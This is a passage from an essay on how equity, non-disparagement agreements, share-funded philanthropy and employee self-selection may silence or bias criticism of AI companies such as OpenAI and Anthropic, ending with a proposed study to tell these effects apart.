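Equity can also keep people quiet without changing what they think. In May 2024 Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that OpenAI had asked departing employees to sign an agreement never to criticise the company or reveal that the agreement existed. Anyone who refused risked losing their vested equity, which they had already earned.

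For example, suppose a researcher leaves with $2 million of vested equity and believes the company's safety testing is inadequate. She can sign, keep the money and say nothing, or she can refuse and be free to speak but risk losing it. Her opinion of the testing is the same either way. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left that spring, refused to sign, although he expected to lose equity worth about 85% of his family's wealth.

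OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company had never taken back anyone's vested equity and that he had not known about the provision that allowed it to. Vox then published company documents with his signature that gave OpenAI this power. Later that month OpenAI told former employees that it would not cancel their vested equity, and Kokotajlo kept his. The company also released former employees from their promises not to criticise it, except where the promise was mutual.

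The threat could have worked even though OpenAI never carried it out, because employees could not know that it wouldn't. It would also have distorted the public record the way unpublished trials distort medical journals. If 40 of 100 former employees think a company is reckless and 30 of those 40 have signed such an agreement, the public hears from at most ten critics.

Once the restriction ends, people should start to speak out if equity had only kept them quiet, but not if it had changed their minds. In June 2024, less than two weeks after OpenAI's reversal, 13 current and former employees of AI companies, most of them from OpenAI, published a letter asking companies to stop using such agreements. The letter is consistent with equity having kept people quiet, but Kokotajlo and some of the other signatories were already willing to speak, so it doesn't show how many people the agreements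 had silenced.

Since January 2026, a California law has barred developers of the most advanced AI models from using contracts to stop safety staff from reporting a catastrophic danger to the authorities or to managers. It does not cover public criticism.

*What could be more topical on the EAF*, from an online forum for effective altruists, describes a critic's allegation that Anthropic put secret non-disparagement clauses in its severance agreements and dropped them only after the criticism of OpenAI. The allegation does not involve the loss of vested equity.

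Equity can discourage criticism even when no contract restricts it. Many of Anthropic's employees cannot sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027, and until then any criticism that lowers the share price also lowers their wealth. But one employee's comments will rarely affect the share price of such a large company, so for most of them this incentive is much weaker than the threat of losing all their shares.

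### How dependence on the share price could spread

In October 2026 Anthropic said it would commit 5% of its shares to a new fund if its stockholders approve. Anthropic's *Investing in the public benefit* (2026) says the board may add another 2% each time the company's value rises by 50% above a baseline. The fund might make large donations to nonprofits.

If the baseline were $1 trillion, the fund would start with $50 billion. If the company's value then rose 50% to $1.5 trillion and the board added 2%, the fund would own 7%, worth $105 billion, more than double its starting value. But Nolan reports that Anthropic's value fell from about $1.76 trillion at the end of its first day to nearer $1 trillion by 28 November, which would have cut a 5% stake from $88 billion to about $50 billion.

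Any nonprofit that hoped for a grant from Anthropic's planned share fund would have an indirect stake in the company. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Leaves Governance Open in 5% Share Fund Plan Ahead of IPO* (2026) reports that Anthropic had not disclosed who would oversee the fund or receive its money, and that it estimated the fund and earlier pledges would together commit about 20% of its shares to public benefit. Anthropic has ruled out using the fund's shares for lobbying or political giving. A think tank's report on AI risk may be neither, so the fund may still pay for advocacy.

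Employees' donations could have a similar effect, because Anthropic matches their gifts of equity with more of its stock. Stan (2026) argues in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* that money for independent scrutiny of AI increasingly depends on the value of the companies under scrutiny. But a charity that sells donated shares immediately and spends the cash over ten years has little reason to care about next year's share price, unless it hopes for another gift. Cameron Meyer Shorb, who runs an animal-welfare nonprofit, told Pollard that effective altruists have learned not to rely too heavily on one funder.

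### Choosing employers and shares to match existing views

People may also choose employers, donors and investments that suit what they already believe. Suppose that 50 of 100 safety researchers think Anthropic does more good than harm, and the other 50 don't. Anthropic hires 40 from the first group and 10 from the second, and pays them all partly in shares. Now 80% of the shareholders think the company does more good than harm, compared with 20% of the other researchers. The odds ratio is 16, although the shares have not changed anyone's mind.

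There is good evidence that this kind of selection happens. Nolan writes that most of Anthropic's early employees came from the AI safety community. Carlsmith spent nearly seven years as a researcher at Coefficient Giving, then called Open Philanthropy, before moving to Anthropic, and wrote long reports there on how AI systems might seek power or deceive the people who train them (*Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, 2025). Carlsmith later signed the July letter, but this concern about AI clearly didn't come from Anthropic stock.

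Even Carlsmith's earlier work had some connection to Anthropic's shares, since Moskovitz, the grantmaker's main donor, invested in the company in 2021 and some of the reports came out after that. But when Carlsmith joined the grantmaker in 2019, it was already setting up a team to study how much was at stake with advanced AI, so its interest in AI risk came before Moskovitz's investment.

Selection explains alarm about AI better than leniency towards Anthropic, because people could fear AI long before the company was founded in 2021 but could not yet have had an opinion of it. Their trust in Anthropic may have come from its founders' reputations, from friendships or from its early promises. Owning shares could then have made that trust harder to give up. It could also have changed their opinions without any self-interest, as it did among the Israeli voters whose views shifted even when they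 had already cashed out.

To separate these explanations, researchers would need to follow the same people over time. They could collect employees' public statements from before they joined Anthropic, while they held its shares and after they sold them. Independent readers could then rate how critical each statement is of Anthropic, with names and dates removed. The ratings should change little across the three periods if selection is the only cause, but criticism should be milder while people hold shares if ownership softens it. Many employees will be free to sell in spring 2027, which will make the comparison easier, although some may sell because they have already lost faith in the company.
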